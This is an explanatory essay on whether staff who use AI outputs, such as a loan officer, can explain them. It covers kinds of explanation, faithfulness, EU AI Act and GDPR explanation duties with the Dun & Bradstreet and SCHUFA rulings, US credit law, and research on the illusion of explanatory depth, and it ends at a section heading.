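# Can ordinary operators explain the AI outputs they are held accountable for?

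## Who has to explain an AI output, and what is there to explain?

Explaining an AI output means saying why an AI system returned a particular result, or what people then did with it. People who did not build the system often have to do this. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices give AI outputs to staff who make decisions about other people, and those staff or their employers may later have to account for the decisions. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all written about the problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "explanation".

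A fictional case helps to distinguish the meanings. A loan officer at a bank enters an application into a system that the bank bought from a software company. The system uses a model, a mathematical procedure that the company fitted to records of past loans, to score the risk that the applicant will fail to repay. The score is high, so the officer refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. The officer could truthfully say that the score was high, but few applicants would accept that as an answer.

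### Provider, deployer, operator, affected person

The software company is the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it to others. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Both terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and their definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The applicant is the affected person. The loan officer is the operator, which here means a person who uses a model's output in their work and did not build the model. The Act uses "operator" differently, to cover providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain, so the bank is an operator under the Act but its loan officer ordinarily is not.

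The narrower sense is close to the one in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which defines operators as those who give a system its inputs and receive its outputs directly. It separates them from "executors", who make the decision that the output informs. In its loan example, the staff who meet customers are operators who only pass on the result, and the executors are senior employees who decided in advance what would follow from each score. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), by contrast, a loan officer or risk manager has the final word, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides the recommendation. The officer in the present case has that power. If bank policy had dictated the outcome, she would be reporting a decision that other people had made, and they would be the ones to answer the applicant's question.

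Being asked for an explanation is different from being blamed. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), accountability means that one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an account of what it did and why that was right. The forum might be a court, a superior or an auditor. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. But the actor gives the account before the forum judges the conduct, and the judgement may be favourable. The officer could explain herself well and be told that she acted properly. She could also be unable to explain a refusal that nobody thinks was wrong.

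The two can therefore fail separately. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), using a scheme from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, distinguishes cases in which nobody is to blame from cases in which nobody can explain why the thing happened. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further. They argue that people who delegate work to AI agents have a duty to answer, whether or not they are at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Applied to lending, this reasoning places the duty more on the bank, which chose the model and set the terms of its use, than on the officer.

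In practice, the officer may be the first person questioned and blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can be held responsible for a failure despite having had limited control over the automated system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full during the accident and misled them. They did make serious mistakes, including shutting off the emergency pumps, and newspapers reported human error. An officer who sees only a score is in a much milder version of the same position.

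*Follow the Norm* (2026) applies a more even-handed reading of Bovens to AI, in which several actors answer for a system's design, use and outcomes. That seems right for the loan. It also means that no single person at the bank needs to know everything the applicant might ask.

### Five things an explanation can state

The applicant's "why" could be a request for any of the following, and a truthful officer might have one and lack the others.

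1. What part the output played in the decision: "The score was above the level at which I usually refuse, and nothing else in your file outweighed it."
2. Which inputs the model used: "It went by your income, your debts and your repayment record."
3. Which changes would have altered the output: "Without the second loan, the score would have been low enough."
4. How the model computes its outputs: "This is the rule that turns any application into a score."
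5. Why relying on the model is justified: "The bank has compared its scores with what past borrowers went on to do."

The officer can describe the part the output played without knowing anything about the model. She needs to know only the bank's procedure and her own reasoning. The procedure should be easy to describe, but her reasoning might not be, because to say how much the score influenced her, she would have to know what she would have decided without it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act gives some affected persons a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives an example of a record that could support such an explanation: logs of what an operator could see when approving a decision, kept alongside the decision itself.

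"Which inputs the model used" can mean which facts went into the model or which of those facts affected this score. The officer can answer the first question from the application form and the provider's documentation, unless the bank also feeds in data she never sees, such as a credit agency's file. The form does not show which facts affected the score, so for the second question she would need a feature attribution, an explanation that rates how much each input contributed to the output, or some way to experiment with the model.

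She could also experiment to find out which changes would have altered the output, for example by entering the application again without the second loan and looking at the new score. A statement that a particular change would have altered the output is a counterfactual explanation. Knowing which inputs mattered most is not enough to give one. A large old debt may have contributed most to the score, while the smallest change sufficient to alter the output is closing a minor credit card.

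*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found that some people do make this mistake, taking a correct answer to one question as the answer to another. The researchers interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a fictional application for a higher credit card limit, showed them three kinds of explanation one at a time, and asked the same four questions about each. No single explanation answered all four. When shown a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest set of changes that would alter the decision, seven of the nine assumed that the factors in that set had mattered most. When shown feature attributions, four assumed that an input's current contribution showed how changing that input would move the score. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these errors are among loan officers, who also know more about credit.

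To explain the computation itself, the officer would need to know the general rule, and she depends on the provider for that. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) call a model a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but struggle to understand how one leads to the other. They say this may be because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. More training would not give the officer access to a secret model.

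Justification, by contrast, concerns the model's record and has little to do with this applicant. The officer would need to know how often the scores turn out wrong, and for whom. The model that Chromik and colleagues built for their lending experiment predicted default correctly in 83 per cent of the cases they had held back for checking, and the credit model of Xuan and colleagues reached 73 per cent. These averages are a start, but they don't show whether the errors are concentrated among people like the applicant. Justification can be strong even when nobody explains the mechanism. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, a problem so well studied and validated in use that people trust the system without an explanation. They think explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement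 of the problem leaves something out, such as a notion of fairness in lending too abstract to write fully into the system.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the refusal of a single loan application as their example. A global explanation is an account of how the model behaves across all inputs, for instance that it scores applicants with short credit histories as riskier whatever their income. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are usually local, while a full account of the computation would be global. The officer needs a local explanation for each applicant, but she will see many applicants and may naturally infer from their cases how the whole model behaves. Chromik and colleagues point out that explanation tools commonly leave users to make this inference themselves.

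An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to its reader. Suppose the officer tells the applicant that his debts are too high for his income, which any banker would find convincing. If the score in fact came mostly from the applicant's postcode, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant may spend a year paying off debts to no purpose.

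Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' work without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the displays that looked better and would make better decisions, even though every display misrepresented how the model reached its output. When legal consequences depend on an explanation, as when a judge consults a prediction of reoffending, they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

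On their view, faithfulness does come in degrees, and researchers can test for it by intervening on the model. One such test, from earlier work cited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. If the explanations stay the same, they did not describe what the model had learned. The paper applies the distinction to recent tools that describe a language model's internal states in words. Such a tool might report that the model was deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. A loan officer cannot run such tests on the bank's system.

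The loan officer could, however, take a forward simulation test herself, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a new case. A colleague covers the score on the next application, and the officer guesses whether it is high or low. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the target is the model's output, whether or not it is correct, so an officer with thirty years in lending may be very good at telling who will repay and still do poorly on the test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, where the person has already seen one output with its explanation and predicts what happens when an input changes.

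Passing such a test is limited evidence of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, with highlighting to mark the parts that determined the classification. The task was deliberately artificial so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants who made accurate predictions still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. An officer might likewise learn to predict the scores but still give applicants a false explanation of how they are produced.

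### Why there are no reasons to read off

If the model is a small scoring table, the provider can almost look up the reasons for a score. For example, a bank might give 40 points for a missed payment in the past year, 25 for a second open loan and 15 for less than two years in the present job, and refuse anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with the missed payment and the second loan has 65. The loan officer can see which inputs counted and by how much, and that removing either one would bring the total under 60. The same table gives the rule for every other applicant. It doesn't show why a missed payment gets 40 points rather than 20, so even here the justification has to come from somewhere else.

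A neural network, one common type of model, multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this with the results, layer after layer. A small network for credit scoring may have thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions. The provider can print out every parameter, but none of them stands for "missed payment" the way a line in the table does. Training adjusts them all together until the outputs fit past cases, without anyone writing down a reason. The effect of one input can depend on the values of all the other inputs.

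A model can also be too large to understand even when each of its parts is easy to follow. Chromik and colleagues' lending model was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each application. A person can follow any one of the trees, but the researchers consider it unfeasible to understand how all 100 behave together, even though the model had only seven inputs.

People therefore construct an explanation of such a model afterwards, and it is shorter than the thing it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it must lose information and that for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Some researchers would rather build models simple enough to read. The scoring table supports their view, but a model can have a simple form and still be hard to understand, as a table with 600 lines would be for the officer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the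 common assertion that linear models, which include points tables, are interpretable while deep neural networks are not. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other.

The officer could tell the applicant a good deal, but she knows some of it better than the rest. Which of the five things can an operator state truthfully, and would the operator notice when they cannot? People don't always notice when they lack an answer. Xuan and colleagues' participants rarely concluded that an explanation lacked what they were looking for, and usually made an assumption of their own and carried on. Across 97 user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues found in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) that explanations increased people's sense of understanding a model but had mixed effects on the understanding they showed when tested. Long before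 that, psychologists had described a similar gap between how well people think they understand things like bicycles and tides and how well they actually do, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth.

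## What does the law require, and of whom?

Explanation duties are legal or professional requirements to explain a decision or the AI output behind it. They fall almost entirely on organisations, which in lending means the bank that used the model, the company that built it, or the agency that sold the score. A loan officer does not break any law by overestimating how well she understands the model. She is involved because the bank can only explain its decisions through its employees, and she is the one who remembers the file.

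In the European Union, the duties come mainly from the AI Act and the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. In the United States, the clearest duty comes from a 1970s credit statute that isn't specific to AI. These laws differ on who must explain and what counts as an explanation.

### The AI Act's chain of duties

The AI Act's explanation duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the relevant ones are listed by use in Annex III. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications, decide who is eligible for public benefits, and triage emergency patients. Loan officers, recruiters, caseworkers and some nurses therefore work with listed systems. Lawyers in private practice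 mostly do not, because the entry on justice covers tools for judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution.

A bank can't take its system off the high-risk list by leaving the final decision to a person. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is something a high-risk system must have anyway. The provider can itself conclude that a system poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. A tool that sorts a caseworker's incoming documents might qualify for this exemption, but a credit score would not, because the Act denies the exemption to systems that profile people.

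For systems that stay on the list, Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its outputs and use them appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions cover things such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain an output, but they need not describe how the model works. The provider must describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters in the technical documentation, which it prepares for regulators and which the bank may never see.

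Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its fourth paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that they can do the following:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
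- interpret the output correctly, with the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The list does not require them to understand how the model computes its scores. An officer could satisfy most of it with a good knowledge of where the scores tend to go wrong, which is closer to knowing whether relying on the model is justified than to knowing how it works. The whole list is also qualified by the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", and it describes what the system must enable people to do. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether a particular officer can do it.

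Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it requires nothing more. A bank might assign oversight to its risk department. A loan officer who used the output every day would then not be an overseer under the Act, and the competence and training requirement would not cover her.

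Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The European Commission first proposed removing the binding duty on companies, as it told member states in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). The final amendment kept a weaker duty, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Providers and deployers must now take measures to support a sufficient level of literacy, whereas before they had to ensure it. A bank that runs a decent course has probably complied, even if some of its officers learn little from it.

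The chain ends with Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Under the European Commission's text, this right applies only if the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that falls under the Act only because it is part of a medical device belongs to Annex I, so a patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role.

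Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer alone. If the applicant gets no explanation, the bank has failed in its duty under the Act, whatever the officer's employment contract says about her part in it. But the bank will have to get some of the explanation from the officer, because the score's role depends partly on how she used it, and only she knows whether she looked at anything else. Other parts have to come from the provider. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes information supplied under Article 13 as material the deployer could use for its Article 86 explanation. If the provider's instructions contain little about individual outputs, the bank will have little material to use.

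How much the explanation must contain is debatable. Suppose the bank writes, "We use a system that estimates the risk of non-payment. Your score was above the level at which we usually refuse, and the officer found nothing in your file to outweigh it." This explanation describes the role of the system and, on a narrow reading, the main elements of the decision, but it does not tell the applicant why the score was high.

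The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, wants much more. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation should cover the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. It should also enable consumers to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities under Article 85. BEUC asks for official guidelines to this effect. It also wants deployers to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly whenever they think they owe no explanation. It warns that the right could otherwise become a formality.

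BEUC bases its case on the purpose of the right. This is reasonable, because a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have anything to complain about. The wording of Article 86 gives the case less support. It refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision but, unlike the GDPR, does not mention the system's logic. A loan officer would also have difficulty reporting that a model learned from biased data. If BEUC's reading were adopted, the bank would need the provider's help with nearly every explanation.

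*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also uses credit scoring as its example and favours a broad reading, but for a different reason. It argues that existing methods of generating explanations are inadequate for the purpose, and proposes "justifiable AI" as the aim. Under that approach, the bank would tell an applicant less about how the score was produced and more about why the bank is entitled to rely on it.

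### Does Article 86 already apply?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed most of these duties. Articles 13, 14 and 26 are in Chapter III of the Act. Under the amended Article 113, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to high-risk products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

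Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment gives it no date of its own. By the letter of the Act, it has therefore applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer affairs, gave consumers that date in a manual written before the amendment. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk, and it does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

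The Commission answered a question on this point when it presented its proposal to member states in December 2025. It said that provisions such as Article 86 may already apply but have no practical effect yet, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the duty binds nobody. This reasoning depends only on the postponement of Article 6, which is in both the proposal and the final text, although the proposal set the dates by a more flexible mechanism.

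White & Case note that the delay covers only Chapter III and not other obligations relevant to high-risk systems, of which they single out the transparency rules. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), from the German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns clients against assuming a blanket postponement and tells them to check the date of each obligation separately. Neither firm discusses Article 86 by name, but a cautious bank might conclude from their advice that it should have its explanations ready now. An applicant whom the bank refused in autumn 2026 could also argue that Article 86 already applies, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list has already been published. This argument is weak, because the heading of Annex III refers back to Article 6. The Commission's reading seems better, although it does not bind the courts.

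Even if the applicant won the argument, he might never have thought to ask for an explanation, because he might not have known the system was used. Deployers' duty to notify people that a high-risk system is being used on them also does not apply until December 2027. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes this duty together with the others in Article 26.

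Some will wait longer. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a system already on the market before the new date generally comes under the high-risk obligations only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If Article 86 follows the same rule, a bank that keeps its present model unchanged might still owe no explanation under the Act in 2028. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives August 2030 as the final compliance date for systems intended for public authorities. A caseworker could therefore spend several more years using a benefits system that the Act's explanation duties do not cover.

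### The EUR 10 phone contract

European applicants have some rights in the meantime. Article 86 applies only where Union law does not already provide the same right, and for some decisions the GDPR does. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated process has made a decision about them. For years scholars disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts that the word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and that many scholars doubted such a right would be effective.

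In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled whether the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused to conclude or extend a EUR 10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

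Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score had been produced. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

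That court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert said the company would have to provide the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

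The Vienna court wanted checks because there were clear indications that the company's explanation was false. The information CK had received, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had concluded that she could not be relied on to pay EUR 10 a month. CK could not have discovered the problem from the explanation alone, only by seeing that it contradicted the refusal. An unfaithful explanation that agreed with the refusal would have raised no suspicion.

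In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached (paragraph 57). It reasoned that Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view on certain automated decisions and contest them, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

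The same purpose determined the form the explanation has to take. Under paragraph 59, the company cannot comply by sending the person a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough for someone who has to decide whether to object. So the formula on the expert's list would not have counted as an explanation by itself. The company must instead describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data the process used. The complexity of the process does not excuse the company from this duty (paragraph 61).

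For profiling like CK's, the Court added, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without anyone understanding the computation. The Court did not require one, however, and counterfactual explanations also encourage the misreading that Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews.

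The Court also addressed the contradiction between the two results. If Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the profile it supplied to the phone company, she could demand it under her right of access to personal data (paragraph 64). If the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference by setting out how it had arrived at the "actual" one (paragraph 65). The Court's answer to the Vienna court combines the requirements: relevant information about the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form (paragraph 66).

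"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" limits its length. It is hard to meet both requirements when the model is complicated, and a short explanation is also hard to check. If the company pleads trade secrecy, the judgment requires it to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot have a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. The authority or court can therefore examine the information behind the explanation for people like CK, but only after a dispute has begun, and hers had been going on for more than five years.

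Somebody at the phone company had to tell CK that she couldn't have the contract, presumably knowing only the result on a screen. The legal duty to explain that result lay with the firm that had produced it, not with the phone company's staff.

### When is the score the decision?

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies only to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which are those based "solely" on automated processing and which have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If a bank's officers really decide each case, Article 22 does not apply, however much software they use.

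A credit agency can try to avoid these requirements by saying that it only calculates scores and its customers make the decisions. The customers can say that a member of staff made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued along these lines after a lender refused a loan to a woman SCHUFA had scored. When she asked how it had arrived at her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

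The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would usually not have the information the applicant wanted, and the agency, which had it, would not have to provide it. The Court had suspended CK's case to wait for this ruling, under which a scoring company could have to explain a phone company's refusal.

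When a loan officer uses an agency's credit score, which law applies and which company must explain the decision depend on how much the score influenced her, which she may be unable to say. If she relies on it heavily, the score counts as the decision, and the applicant can demand an explanation from the agency under the GDPR. If she treats it as one consideration among several, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act, once it takes effect, would require her bank to explain.

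The legal position is less clear when the bank runs the scoring system itself, as in the fictional case. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only token, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who follows the score every time, forty times a day, might not meet that standard, even if the bank's manual gives her the final decision.

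An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That looks correct for agency scores. It is less convincing for the work operators officially do, in which a recruiter or caseworker considers an output and then decides, because the GDPR right does not clearly cover those decisions and Article 86 was written for them. Which decisions each right covers could still change, because a second part of the Commission's reform package would amend the GDPR. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering that part.

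### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to any creditor that refuses an application or takes certain other "adverse actions", whether or not it used a model. The creditor ordinarily has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the reasons or say that the applicant can request them.

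The reasons a creditor gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The loan officer's reply that "the score was high", though true, would therefore be unlawful as the only reason in an American notice. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be those that actually affected the decision. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the creditor must say so, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

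The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with a person's judgment, which are the kind loan officers usually make. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passed the scoring stage and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from that person's assessment. If the score fell in an inconclusive middle range and an officer refused the application after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both. In that last case, the bank needs the officer to report her own reasons and the system to supply the rest.

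Even with a simple model, "principal reason" can mean different things, because the commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons out of a scoring system. A creditor may compare the applicant on each factor with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison.

The small points table described earlier shows how much can depend on this choice. A missed payment adds 40 points, a second loan 25 and a short time in the job 15, and a total of 60 or more means refusal. The refused applicant has a missed payment and a second loan, so his total is 65. One option is to compare him with the people who only just qualified. They have 55 points, the highest passing total, which is only possible with a missed payment and a short time in the job. He has the same 40 points as they do for the missed payment but 25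 more for his second loan, so the second loan is the principal reason for his refusal.

If we compare him with all applicants instead, and one in ten has missed a payment and half have a second loan, the averages are 4 points for missed payments and 12.5 points for second loans. He is 36 points worse than average on missed payments and 12.5 points worse on second loans, so the main reason is the missed payment. Both answers describe the same table correctly, and both come from methods the commentary accepts. An officer who reads the reason off her screen is unlikely to know which comparison produced it.

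The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a creditor cannot excuse itself from identifying its reasons by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned creditors against simply ticking the nearest item on its sample form when that item does not accurately state the reason. The circulars are the bureau's interpretation of the law, and it can withdraw them when its leadership changes. The requirement to give specific principal reasons does not depend on them, because it is in the statute and the regulation.

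The American duty is narrower than the European ones. The creditor does not have to say what change would have led to approval, how the model works, or whether it is any good. But the duty is definite and has applied for decades, and a bank can train staff to meet it. The applicant whose score came mostly from his postcode would at least have to be told so.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would extend a similar duty beyond credit. It covers "consequential decisions" in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. When a high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision, the law requires the deployer to tell the consumer the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The consumer can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if that is technically feasible.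 The law thus combines the American requirement to give reasons with a requirement, like the one in Article 86, to explain the system's role. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time to reconsider the text. The 2024 text is therefore better read as an example of how to design an explanation duty than as a statement of what a Colorado employer must do today.

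The table matches each law to the five things, set out earlier, that an explanation can state.

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027) | Provider | Deployer | Justification, in the form of accuracy and known risks; help with interpreting outputs, which may include the inputs used |
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26 (same date) | Provider equips the overseers; deployer chooses competent, trained people | Staff who oversee the system | Enough on capacities and limitations to interpret and override outputs; none of the five in full |
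| AI Act, Article 86 (formally from 2 August 2026, in practice probably from 2 December 2027) | Deployer | Affected person | The part the output played; on a broad reading of "main elements", also the inputs used |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), for decisions under Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a scoring agency | Person whose data it processed | The inputs used and, in plain terms, the procedure actually applied; a court may accept the changes that would have altered the output |
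| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor | Credit applicant | The inputs that were the principal reasons; the officer's own reasons where she also assessed the file |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Deployer | Consumer | The part the output played and the principal reasons, with the type and source of the data |

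## How well do people judge their own understanding?

An employee can explain a score honestly only if she can tell what she knows from what she merely thinks she knows. If the loan officer overestimates how well she understands the scoring model, she may confidently give the applicant a wrong explanation, and she will see no reason to ask the provider for help. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since 2002, mostly with zippers, toilets and other household devices.

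*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. On this account, understanding is an ability. People who understand something know what depends on what, so they can say what would have happened if some part had been different. They can show this by controlling the thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it. The feeling tells them when to stop looking for more information, but it is fallible, and people can have it long before they have the ability. A forward simulation test, in which the officer guesses a covered score, measures the ability. Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth mostly measure the feeling, before and after people have had to use the ability.

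### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published the original experiments in 2002. Later researchers describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* and in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011). It went roughly like this:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, from shallow understanding (1) to an expert's understanding (7), with worked examples.
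2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, which only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and rated again.
5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the item at the start.
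6. They rated how well they understood it now.

When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz repeated the procedure, one of their diagnostic questions was how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own understanding substantially lower as they re-rated it, and Ylikoski reports that their ignorance often shocked them. Keil recalls in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that people explaining a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may get only one or two components right.

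According to a blog summary, Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, the fall persisted in a less educated sample, and also when the researchers warned people in advance that they would have to explain. The officer's duty to explain is much the same warning, because she knows from her first day that applicants will ask. If the summary is right, knowing this may not be enough to make her first estimate of her own understanding accurate.

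Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta), and the plots of films. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the overestimate disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and stories. This comparison is the main reason for treating the illusion as separate from general overconfidence, which would make people overrate their knowledge of capitals too.

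*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis with six preregistered experiments, found the illusion for familiar film plots, unlike earlier work, but again not for common procedures. So the officer is probably right that she knows the bank's lending procedure, but her belief that she knows how the model turns an application into a score is the kind people tend to get wrong.

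Candice Mills and Keil reported this error in children in 2004, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites work that found it in both expert and novice adults, so neither youth nor lack of training explains it. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to it too, partly because they rely on the same cognitive abilities as everyone else, and partly because journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is a reason for a bank not to assume that its risk analysts are immune.

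### Why the feeling misleads

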